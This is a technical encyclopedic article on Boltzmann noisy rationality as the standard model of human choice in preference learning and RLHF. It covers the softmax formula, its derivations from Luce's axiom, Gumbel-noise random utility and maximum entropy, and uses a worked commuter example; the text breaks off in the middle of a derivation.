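# Boltzmann noisy rationality as the default model of human choice in preference learning

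## The model and the terms it uses

Boltzmann noisy rationality is a mathematical model of how people choose. It assumes that a person might pick any option but is more likely to pick one that brings more reward, so mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than mistakes that lose a little. Researchers use the model mostly in preference learning, the part of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from what they do. The evidence might be a driver's route, a person's judgment of which of two chatbot answers is better, or an attempt to switch off a robot. The model is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for how likely a physical system is to be in a state of given energy has the same mathematical form.

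Boltzmann noisy rationality is the default model of human choice in much of preference learning. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by collecting numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) ranks the Boltzmann model as the most widely used model of the people who supply the feedback, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard assumption in RLHF.

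### Why a preference learner needs a model of choice

A choice alone does not reveal what a person wants. Someone who takes the motorway home may be in a hurry, dislike the alternatives, or have missed a turning. To infer wants from behaviour, a program needs a rule that gives the probability of each behaviour under each hypothesis about what the person wants. Statisticians call this rule a likelihood. It is also called an observation model, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "behavioural model".

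The simplest observation model assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering a reward from demonstrations, made this assumption. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that it turns every choice into a hard constraint. The chosen option must bring at least as much reward as every other option, and the learner rules out any candidate reward that breaks this constraint.

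A commuter can drive home by the motorway, the high street or a riverside road. She wants to get home early, so the routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her, respectively. She takes the motorway for nine evenings, but on the tenth she misses the junction and ends up on the riverside road. A learner that assumes perfect choice now gives her true reward a probability of zero, because nobody with that reward would ever choose the riverside road. More evenings on the motorway can't correct this, since Bayesian updating multiplies probabilities and zero times anything is zero. The first evening had already ruled out the hypothesis that she prefers scenery. The only obvious hypothesis left is that she doesn't care which road she takes, which fits any choice she makes, so the learner becomes certain of something false.

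People often disagree in real preference data. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey cites two language-model projects in which researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other in about 73% of cases, and hired labellers judging answers to instructions agreed in 72.6%, even after screening. Some of that disagreement must come from people wanting different things. But the more common practice is to fit one shared reward to everybody, which means treating the minority answers as mistakes. A model that assumes people always choose the option with the highest reward can't account for those mistakes.

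Allowing for mistakes also means a learner can outperform its demonstrators, whereas a learner that takes every action at face value can at best copy their errors. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, recovered preferences accurately from demonstrators who acted suboptimally, then computed behaviour that served those preferences better than the demonstrators' own.

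### States, actions and rewards

Preference learning borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation the person is in, such as waiting at a particular junction. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward* is a number for how good a step is by the person's own standards. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as one complete drive home, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many papers call that sum the *return*, and many apply a discount factor so that later rewards count for less. The learner observes the states and actions and has to infer the rewards from them.

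An action's immediate reward is often a poor measure of how good the action is, because it leaves out later rewards. The action's *Q-value* is the total reward a person can expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the commuter pays a toll of 1 on the slip road to the motorway, and the motorway then saves her time worth 3. The immediate reward for turning onto the slip road is −1, but the Q-value is 2.

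The last term is the *choice set*, the options the learner assumes the person chose from. When a labeller compares two answers, the set is those two answers, and everyone can see them. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take it to be every trajectory the person could have produced, and they warn that a learner can get such an unseen set wrong.

### The formula

Write c for an option in the choice set, r(c) for its reward and β for the rationality coefficient. A Boltzmann-rational person picks c with probability

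P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum Σ runs over every option c′ in the choice set, c included. The exponential function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. It turns any reward, even a negative one, into a positive weight, and each extra unit in the exponent multiplies the weight by 2.718. The sum underneath is the normalising sum, or partition function, and it makes the probabilities add to one. The coefficient β is zero or more, and it sets how much the rewards count.

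For the commuter at β = 1, the three weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the middle row below.

| | Motorway (reward 2) | High street (reward 1) | Riverside (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

At β = 0 the rewards have no effect and she chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the motorway approaches 1, so perfect choice is the limiting case of the formula. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The riverside evening has probability 0.09 at β = 1, 0.002 at β = 3, and about two in a billion at β = 10, which is effectively the zero probability that caused the problem described above.

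Choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. The odds of choosing one option over another are exp(β × the gap in their rewards). At β = 1, a gap of 1 means she chooses the motorway over the high street with odds of 2.72 to 1, and the high street over the river with the same odds. Adding 100 to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Closing the riverside road doesn't change the odds between the motorway and the high street, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Doubling the rewards changes the probabilities unless β is halved, so the value of β means little without the unit of reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments.

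When a person acts step by step, Q-values usually replace rewards in the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives both versions, using exp(βR) for one-off choices and exp(βQ) for choices that depend on a state. Ghosal and colleagues use a variant, the soft Q-value, which assumes that the person will also choose noisily later and adds value for the randomness of those later choices.

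I don't think the failure of the perfect-choice model establishes this formula, because a cruder rule would also avoid zero probabilities.

A commuter might take the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random between the other two. She would then drive by the river 5% of the time and along the high street 5% of the time, however bad the river route is. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a related model among those available, in which the expert acts rationally apart from sparse deviations. Under the Boltzmann rule, worse mistakes are less likely. At β = 3, she still takes the high street 5% of the time but the river route only 0.2% of the time. Other arguments, beginning with Luce's choice axiom and random utility, support the exponential form in particular.

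The model assumes that people make worse mistakes less often, which can be false. Horter and colleagues use the example of the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second answer, which cannot be the more probable one. If the correct answer has the higher reward, no β fits this result, because the formula never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. The closest fit to a majority error is β = 0, which treats the answers as coin flips.

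### From a choice back to a reward

The Boltzmann model gives the probability of each choice when the reward is known. A preference learner observes the choice and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the reward. The updated probability of each candidate reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed choice under that reward.

Suppose the learner has two candidate reward functions for the commuter. Under "speed", the motorway, high street and river are worth 2, 1 and 0, and under "scenery" they are worth 0, 1 and 2. The learner gives each candidate a prior probability of 50%, assumes β = 1, and sees her take the motorway once.

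| Candidate | Before | Probability of the motorway | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.88 |
| Scenery | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.12 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.378. One drive has moved the odds from even to 7.4 to 1. With β = 3, the same drive would have moved them to about 403 to 1. With β = 0, they would have stayed even, because random behaviour carries no information about what a person wants. A drive along the high street would also have left the odds unchanged, at any β, because it has the same probability under both candidates.

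If "she doesn't care" is added as a third candidate for the ten evenings and all three start with equal probability, then at β = 1, nine motorway drives and one by the river give "speed" a probability of 99.3%. The missed junction counts against the true reward, but the other nine evenings outweigh it. This calculation multiplies the probabilities of the ten choices, which is valid only if each evening's choice is independent of the others once the reward is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir make the same assumption about their expert in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they list as an advantage of their method that the expert need not be infallible.

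The calculation gets harder as the number of candidate reward functions grows. Ghosal and colleagues kept it exact in small grid worlds by limiting the space of rewards to 1,000 points. Ramachandran and Amir drew samples instead, which requires only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates and so avoids one intractable sum. For language models, engineers usually don't compute the full distribution and instead train a neural network to find a single reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as the standard procedure before proposing a shortcut.

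### Names and notations

Several disciplines use the formula, and each has its own name for it.

| Name | Where it is common | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Machine learning | The function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities |
| Multinomial logit | Economics | Choice among a finite set of options |
| Luce rule | Psychology | Choice in proportion to positive weights, here exp(β r(c)) |
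| Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution | Physics | The same form, with energy and a minus sign in place of reward |
| Boltzmann policy | Reinforcement learning | The formula applied to the actions in each state |
| Bradley-Terry model | Paired comparisons, RLHF | The case of two options |

With two options a and b, the formula becomes P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b)))), the S-shaped logistic curve. If β = 1 and the reward of a is 1 higher than that of b, the person has a 73% chance of choosing a. The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea from picking one option to ranking several.

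The symbols cause more confusion than the names. Ghosal and colleagues warn in a footnote that papers sometimes write the coefficient as α and sometimes as its inverse, 1/β. The inverse of the coefficient is the temperature, often written T, so 1/T appears where β would. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls β a "temperature parameter" but multiplies the Q-value by it, so raising β makes choices less random, the opposite of what raising a temperature does. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) uses costs, which people want to keep low, so its exponent has a minus sign.

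| Work | Symbol | Name in the work | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | α | Confidence in the expert | Less random choice |
| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis | η | Inverse temperature | Less random choice |
| *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | α | Rationality coefficient | Less random choice |
| Horter and colleagues | β | Rationality parameter | Less random choice |
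| *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* | β | Inverse temperature, or precision | Less random choice |
| *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* | β | Temperature parameter | Less random choice |
| Rafailov and colleagues | β | Strength of the KL penalty | Trained model stays closer to its starting point |

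The last row lists a different quantity. Rafailov and colleagues train a language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is their β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. Here λ replaces their β, to distinguish it from the rationality coefficient. The best model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/λ), so λ divides the reward, whereas the rationality coefficient multiplies it. λ also describes the model being trained rather than the person who judged the answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses β in the same way as Rafailov and colleagues.

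λ is easiest to confuse with the rationality coefficient in the loss function that Rafailov and colleagues derive. There λ multiplies a difference inside a logistic function, exactly where Horter and colleagues put the rationality coefficient. The difference is between the log-ratios of two answers, where an answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This log-ratio stands in for the reward only after it is multiplied by λ. The labeller's rationality coefficient does not appear in the loss because the derivation starts from a Bradley-Terry formula that omits it, which amounts to setting it to 1.

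## How Luce's choice axiom and random utility lead to the formula

The Boltzmann formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead assumed a condition of this kind and derived the weights from it. Another line of work, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone began in 1927, supposes that people always pick whatever seems best to them at the moment, and that what seems best varies randomly. Both approaches lead to the formula, but each needs an extra assumption.

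### Luce's axiom

The axiom links choices from a set to choices from part of that set. Write P(a; A) for the probability of choosing option a from the set A, and P(B; A) for the probability that the choice from A is one of the options in a smaller set B. Luce assumed that, for every option a in B,

P(a; A) = P(a; B) × P(B; A)

The commuter's choices at β = 1 satisfy this. She avoids the motorway with probability 0.33 when all three roads are open, and takes the high street with probability 0.73 when only the high street and the riverside road are open. The product is 0.24, which is the probability that she takes the high street when all three are open.

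If no option has zero probability, the proof that weights exist is short. Let T be the set of all options, and let each option's weight be its probability of winning from the full set, v(c) = P(c; T). For any smaller set B containing c, the axiom gives P(c; T) = P(c; B) × P(B; T). But P(B; T) is just the sum of the weights in B, so dividing by it gives

P(c; B) = v(c) / Σ v(b)

where the sum runs over every option b in B. Each option carries the same positive weight into every choice set, and its probability is its share of the total weight there. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing, so only their ratios have meaning. The converse holds too: any rule of this form satisfies the axiom, because the total weight of B cancels out of the product.

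The odds of choosing a over b are v(a)/v(b), which doesn't depend on any other option, so IIA holds. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that the axiom and IIA are equivalent. They also prove that, under the axiom, if all options have positive probability in every pair, they also do in every larger set.

### From weights to an exponential

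Luce's rule contains no exponential, but any positive weight v(c) can be written as the exponential of its logarithm. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) uses this step, with u(c) = ln v(c), to turn Luce's rule into the logit model. This u only re-expresses the weight. Preference learning further assumes that u is β times the reward, which has a meaning of its own because it adds up along a trajectory.

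Luce's axiom permits other links between reward and weight. If the weight equals the reward and the three roads are worth 3, 2 and 1, the commuter takes them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which satisfies the axiom. But if we add 100 to every reward because each road also gets her home to dinner, the weights become 103, 102 and 101. She then takes each road with probability close to 1/3, even though the differences in reward haven't changed.

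To rule this out, assume that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards. Let the weight be f(r) for some unknown function f. The assumption is that f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y) for some function g. Take three options with rewards x, y and z. The odds of the x option over the z option equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z, because f(y) cancels. Writing s for x − y and t for y − z,

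g(s + t) = g(s) × g(t)

This is a version of Cauchy's functional equation. If g is continuous and positive, then g(t) = exp(βt) for some constant β, so f(x) must be proportional to exp(βx). If more reward never makes an option less likely, β cannot be negative.

In the commuter example, the riverside road, the high street and the motorway are worth 0, 1 and 2, and equal gaps in reward must give equal odds. If the high street has k times the weight of the riverside road, the motorway has k times the weight of the high street, so the weights are 1, k and k². The weight grows by a constant factor with each unit of reward, which makes it an exponential function of reward. The argument needs at least three options, because two roads have only one gap between them and there would be no second gap to compare it with. It also needs rewards that could take any value. If the only possible rewards were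 0, 1 and 3, other functions would satisfy the equation as well.

The assumption about differences is plausible when the common amount is irrelevant. A toll on every road shouldn't change which road the commuter takes. The assumption is less plausible when people judge in proportions. For example, a commuter might care about saving five minutes on a ten-minute drive but not on a two-hour one. One can keep the formula by making reward depend on the logarithm of driving time, but that is a claim about what she wants, and the learner has to get it right. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* treats the assumption as testable. In that paper, positivity and IIA do not determine the utility function, and the main condition that makes utility linear in an option's measured attributes is that adding the same amount to every option leaves choices unchanged.

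### Thurstone's noisy comparisons

Thurstone, who was looking for laws of perception and judgement, proposed that each object a produces a momentary impression equal to a fixed value u(a) plus random noise, and that a person comparing two objects picks the one with the larger impression. In his Case V, the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every object. If the noise terms are independent with standard deviation σ, the probability of picking a over b is Φ((u(a) − u(b))/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

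Thurstone adopted the normal distribution because it fitted his data closely, but he had no theory of choice that led to it. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) quotes Thurstone's remark that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried."

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item in a paired comparison a positive number and set the probability that a beats b to a's number divided by the sum of the two. This is Luce's rule for two options, published seven years before Luce's book. A table in the book shows that, for pairs, the axiom and Thurstone's Case V make almost identical predictions. Adams and Messick had already found the reason in 1957. A model of Thurstone's kind with independent noise agrees with Luce's axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms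 is logistic, and the logistic curve looks much like the normal curve used in Case V.

Economists call Thurstone's construction a random utility model. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) credits Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block with bringing Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960. Block and Marschak proved that every Luce rule can be generated by a random utility model, but their proof didn't identify the noise distribution. Holman and Marley identified it in a result that Luce and Suppes reported in 1965.

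McFadden also explains that the construction appealed to economists because a person who draws fresh values before each choice and then picks the best option is mathematically the same as a series of different people who each have fixed values and choose once. The formula can therefore describe a population in which nobody makes a mistake, so a good fit to pooled choices doesn't show that the minority choices were errors.

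### Deriving softmax from Gumbel noise

Suppose a person picks the option with the highest r(c) + ε(c), where the noise terms ε(c) are independent and each satisfies

Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

This is the Gumbel distribution. Yellott calls it the double exponential, and McFadden calls it the Weibull, a name statisticians now usually use for a different distribution. It has a long tail on the high side, so an option is sometimes greatly overvalued but rarely undervalued by as much.

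Yellott proves that this noise gives Luce's rule by treating the choice as a race between random waiting times. Let Y be a random waiting time with Pr(Y > y) = exp(−y), and set ε = −ln(Y)/β. Then ε ≤ x exactly when Y ≥ exp(−βx), which happens with probability exp(−exp(−βx)), so ε has the required distribution.

Now write w(c) for exp(β r(c)), the Boltzmann weight. The noisy value of an option becomes

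r(c) + ε(c) = ln(w(c)/Y(c)) / β

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the option with the highest noisy value has the smallest Y(c)/w(c). This ratio is also a waiting time, and it exceeds y with probability exp(−w(c)y). The person therefore chooses as if each option had an alarm clock and they took the option whose clock rang first, where options with larger weights have clocks that ring sooner on average.

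For c to win at time y, its clock must ring then, with density w(c) exp(−w(c)y), while every other clock is still silent. Multiplying these probabilities puts the total of all the weights, W, in the exponent. Adding up over all possible times gives

P(c) = ∫ w(c) exp(−Wy) dy = w(c)/W

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is exp(β r(c)) divided by the normalising sum, exactly the Boltzmann formula.

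The derivation also shows that the rationality coefficient β is the inverse of the noise scale, which is measured in units of reward. Standard Gumbel noise, with β = 1, has variance π²/6. Dividing the noise by β gives a variance of π²/(6β²), or a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 1, the commuter's noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, which is more than the reward gap of 1 between the motorway and the high street. At β = 3, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the commuter usually takes the motorway. The noise has a non-zero mean, but it is the same for every option, so it cancels out of the comparison.

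### What pairs leave open

Holman and Marley showed that Gumbel noise is enough for Luce's rule. Yellott asked whether it is also necessary, assuming that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed and that their differences have a continuous distribution function that strictly increases over the whole number line. The answer depends on how many options people choose between. For pairs, other kinds of noise also reproduce Luce's rule. The mirror image of Gumbel noise, with the long tail on the low side, works because the difference between two such terms is still logistic. Yellott also cites a third distribution, constructed by Laha in 1964, but says nobody would want to base a theory of choice on it, since the expression that defines it fills at least a page.

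When people also choose from triples, only double exponential (Gumbel) noise gives choices that satisfy Luce's choice axiom. Yellott's theorem applies to experiments that measure choice probabilities for every subset of a set of three or more options, including the pairs. In the commuter example with β = 1, adding a third option distinguishes the Gumbel distribution from its mirror image.

| Choice | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image noise |
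|---|---|---|
| Motorway over high street | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| High street over riverside | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Motorway over riverside | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Motorway, all three open | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| High street, all three open | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Riverside, all three open | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Evenings with only two roads open could not distinguish the two columns, however many were observed. With all three open, the riverside road is chosen over both of the others only when it has a large error in its favour, and large errors in that direction are rarer under the mirror-image distribution.

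The same asymmetry matters when a person is asked for the worst option instead of the best. Luce proved in 1959 that if the person names the option with the highest noisy value as best and the one with the lowest as worst, no noise distribution satisfies his axiom for both questions, except when all options are equally likely. With Gumbel noise at β = 1, the commuter would name the riverside road as the worst 70% of the time and the motorway 5% of the time, whereas Luce's rule with the rewards reversed gives 67% and 9%. Yellott restores the axiom for both questions by supposing that a person asked for the worst option reverses the fixed values but not the noise. A learner that fits the Boltzmann formula to "which of these is worst?" answers relies on this psychological assumption.

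Yellott's uniqueness theorem also depends on the noise terms being independent. Adding the same random amount to every option's utility changes no choice, so if the noise terms can be correlated, choices alone cannot identify their distribution.

#### Coffee, tea and milk

Uniqueness doesn't explain why the noise should be Gumbel, but Yellott found a condition weaker than Luce's axiom that leads to this distribution. Imagine
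 someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing one from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases, for any k. Yellott calls this invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set.

In a Thurstone-style model, each cup has its own noise, and coffee wins if the best of its k cups beats the best of the others. If one noise term is below x with probability F(x), the largest of k independent terms is below x with probability F(x) raised to the power k. For Gumbel noise, also called double exponential, this is the same curve moved to the right by ln(k)/β. The curves for coffee, tea and milk all move by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise has this property for every k.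 With normal noise, the largest of ten draws has only about 59% of the spread of a single draw, so ten copies of every drink would make the favourite more likely to win. If the noise has an upper limit, enough copies make the favourite almost certain to win.

The condition is appealing, but it relies on giving each identical cup its own noise. A person who feels like coffee this morning would presumably be equally happy with any cup of it. If all the coffee shares one noise term, adding cups doesn't change the choice probabilities under any noise distribution, so the condition no longer picks out the Gumbel. The main objection to IIA, which concerns near-duplicates of just one option, also targets the assumption of independent noise.

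#### How far apart the models are

Many preference learners use only pairs, such as two chatbot answers. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that Luce's axiom does not constrain such data, because any smaller set drawn from a pair leaves no real choice. A related condition, Luce's product rule, can still constrain pairwise choices. It requires that, for any three options, the probability of the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" equal the probability of the reverse cycle. This is the chaining of odds from the Cauchy step, written for pairs.

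Choice data can therefore be evidence against the logistic curve, but the alternative models make similar predictions. Suppose a beats b with the same probability that b beats c. Each model then predicts how often a beats c. Luce's rule multiplies the odds, while Thurstone's Case V adds the normal scores. In a third model, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, an animal chooses an option only after a fluctuating level of excitation passes that option's threshold.

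| a over b, and b over c | a over c, Luce | a over c, Thurstone | a over c, Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 99.990% | 99.9998% | 99.980% |

Separating Luce from Thurstone by two standard errors in the second row would take about 2,800 comparisons of a with c, even if the two 75% figures were known exactly. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's many paired comparisons very well.

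The models diverge in the tails. In the last row, c beats a about once in 10,000 comparisons under Luce and fewer than twice in a million under Thurstone. Under the logistic curve, a 99% preference implies a reward gap 4.2 times as large as a 75% preference does, but under the normal curve the gap is only 3.4 times as large. Choosing the logistic curve for convenience therefore also affects how much extra reward a learner infers from a near-unanimous preference.

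Larger choice sets give better tests, even when the data don't include every combination of options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give an example with four options in which the data cover the triple a, b and c, plus each of those three paired with d. Neither Luce's axiom nor his product rule can be tested on these data. But no set of fixed weights can explain the results if people choose a over d more often than they choose b over d, yet choose b more often than a from the triple. Their general condition compares products of choice probabilities around any cycle of overlapping sets.

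### What McFadden added

With Luce's axiom alone, every option has its own weight, and the only way to learn the weight is to watch people choose. A road that nobody has built yet has no weight at all. McFadden made the weight a function of things one can measure, such as

u(c) = θ₁ × minutes + θ₂ × cost

with further terms for other attributes. The weight is exp(u(c)), and the analyst estimates the θ coefficients from observed choices. Two coefficients can cover any number of routes, including planned ones. Reward learning relies on the same step when it fits one reward function to recorded choices and then uses it to score options that nobody has compared.

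Random utility also changed how economists treated scatter in their data. McFadden (2000) recalled in *Economic Choices* that consumer theory had restricted average behaviour but had not accounted for the spread of responses around the average, which economists attributed to measurement error. In a random utility model, the same account of choice explains the average and the spread, so the data can help to estimate both.

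McFadden tested the approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers before the service began and interviewed the same people again in 1975. He recounts in Access Magazine that the official forecast had BART carrying about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3%. The actual figure was 6.2%. He says his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses. This is good evidence that the method can forecast demand for a new option, but weaker evidence that the model described how people chose, since some of its errors may have cancelled.

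### Description or standard of rationality?

Luce meant the axiom as a standard of rationality from the start. In 1977, he wrote that its greatest strength was perhaps "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". He saw it as a natural probabilistic version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's principle that adding an option a person would not choose doesn't change what they do choose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who quote the passage, find the same claim in his publications of 1957 and 1959.

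According to an appreciation of Luce in Decision Science News, his 1959 book also applied the axiom to behaviour, including signal detection, learning and the scaling of sensations, and aimed more to find out what simple assumptions imply than to fit data. Luce remarked in 1977 that people continued to use the axiom partly because it served as a standard. This does not imply that people obey it.

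Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make the claim precise by dropping the requirement that every option have some chance of being chosen. They show that the axiom then describes a choice in two stages. The person first keeps only the options that are best under a consistent preference, and then picks among those with probabilities proportional to their Luce weights. They regard the requirement as unduly restrictive because it can allow choices of plainly inferior options. Allowing such choices is what makes the requirement useful in preference learning, because without it one missed junction can rule out the commuter's true reward.

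Luce's axiom requires choices to be consistent across choice sets, but it doesn't require them to be good. Suppose the commuter still wants above all to get home early, but her weights are 1 for the motorway, 2.72 for the high street and 7.39 for the riverside road. She would take the riverside road, her worst option, about two evenings in three and still satisfy the axiom exactly. The Boltzmann model is a model of noisy *rationality* because it also assumes that the weights rise with reward.

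## How maximum entropy and the cost of information lead to the same formula

Luce's axiom is about consistency between choice sets, and Thurstone's construction is about noise in how a person values each option. The Boltzmann formula also solves an optimisation problem that trades average reward against randomness. In one version of the problem, a modeller wants to assume as little as possible about the person choosing. In others, choosing precisely takes the person effort. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the two kinds of version support different conclusions.

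### The most random choice with a given average reward

Suppose a modeller knows that the commuter's three roads are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her and that the roads she takes are worth 1.575 on average, but knows nothing else about how she chooses. Many sets of probabilities would give that average. The modeller follows the principle of maximum entropy and picks the most random set, meaning the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c). Entropy is zero if she always takes the same road and reaches its maximum of 1.10 if she takes all three equally often.

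| Motorway | High street | Riverside | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.575 | 0.83 |
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 0 | 1.575 | 0.68 |
| 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.575 | 0.52 |

In the lower two rows, she never takes one of the roads, which the modeller has no evidence for. The top row is the Boltzmann formula at β = 1. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit the physicist E. T. Jaynes with showing the connection in 1957, when he reinterpreted statistical mechanics using information theory.

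To derive the formula, fix the average reward at m and attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint:

L = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) + β(Σ p(c) r(c) − m) + μ(Σ p(c) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

−ln p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0

So p(c) = exp(μ − 1) × exp(β r(c)). The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option, and since the probabilities must add to one, it equals one over the sum of exp(β r(c)) across all options. Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

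The rationality coefficient β appears here as the multiplier on the reward constraint, so it is the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the average reward rises. Raising the average reward by 0.01 lowers that entropy by about 0.01 at β = 1 and by about 0.03 at β = 3.

The exponential form comes from holding the average reward fixed. If the modeller knew the average *logarithm* of the reward instead, the same steps would give weights of r(c) to the power β. At β = 1, choice probabilities are proportional to reward, a rule that Luce's axiom also allows.

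The result also depends on how randomness is measured. Replacing entropy with 1 − Σ p(c)² makes the probabilities linear in reward, at 62%, 33% and 5% for the commuter. If her average reward rose above 1.67, the probability of taking the riverside road would drop to exactly zero, and one missed junction could again rule out her true reward. Pitis tested the Tsallis entropies, a family that includes both measures. He fixed the values of two options at 1 and 0 and drew the values of the others at random 500 times. Only ordinary entropy kept the odds between the two fixed options constant.

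#### Satisficing

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. Jeon and colleagues represent this as an average reward that falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Maximising entropy under that constraint gives the Boltzmann formula, with one value of β for each ε.

| β | Average reward | Shortfall ε |
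|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 1.58 |

A larger tolerated shortfall always means a smaller β, because the average reward rises with β. The rate of increase equals the variance of the reward she receives, which is positive unless all the roads are equally good. A shortfall above 1 means she does worse than choosing at random, which requires a negative β.

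Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, because their constraint applies to the average, whereas Simon's satisficer judges each option. Suppose the commuter accepts any road worth at least 1 and takes the first acceptable road she thinks of. She might split her evenings equally between the motorway and the high street and never drive by the river. Her shortfall is 0.5, for which the Boltzmann formula gives 62%, 27% and 12%. A modeller who knows only the shortfall can defend those figures as a cautious guess, but they don't describe her choices. In practice the modeller doesn't know the shortfall either, so the derivation replaces one unknown number with another.

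### Paying to move away from a default

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012), the person choosing does the optimising. Before she thinks about the options, she has a default probability q(c) of taking each option c. Thinking lets her change those probabilities, at a cost.

Three assumptions determine the cost of narrowing down the possibilities: it depends only on the probability of what remains, it rises as that probability falls, and it is the same whether the narrowing happens in one step or two. If f(x) is the cost of narrowing to something with probability x, the last assumption requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). Only positive multiples of −ln x satisfy all three, so each halving of the probability adds the same cost. Ortega and Braun write the multiple as 1/β. They compare the cost to the work needed to push a gas molecule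 into a smaller part of its box at constant temperature, because that work also grows with the logarithm of the compression.

The cost of moving from q to new probabilities p is then 1/β times the KL divergence, Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)). The person wants to maximise

Σ p(c) r(c) − (1/β) Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c))

The solution takes two lines. Let p\*(c) = q(c) exp(β r(c))/Z, where Z = Σ q(c) exp(β r(c)). Solving this for r(c) and substituting it into the objective turns the net value of any p into

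(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) × KL divergence of p from p\*

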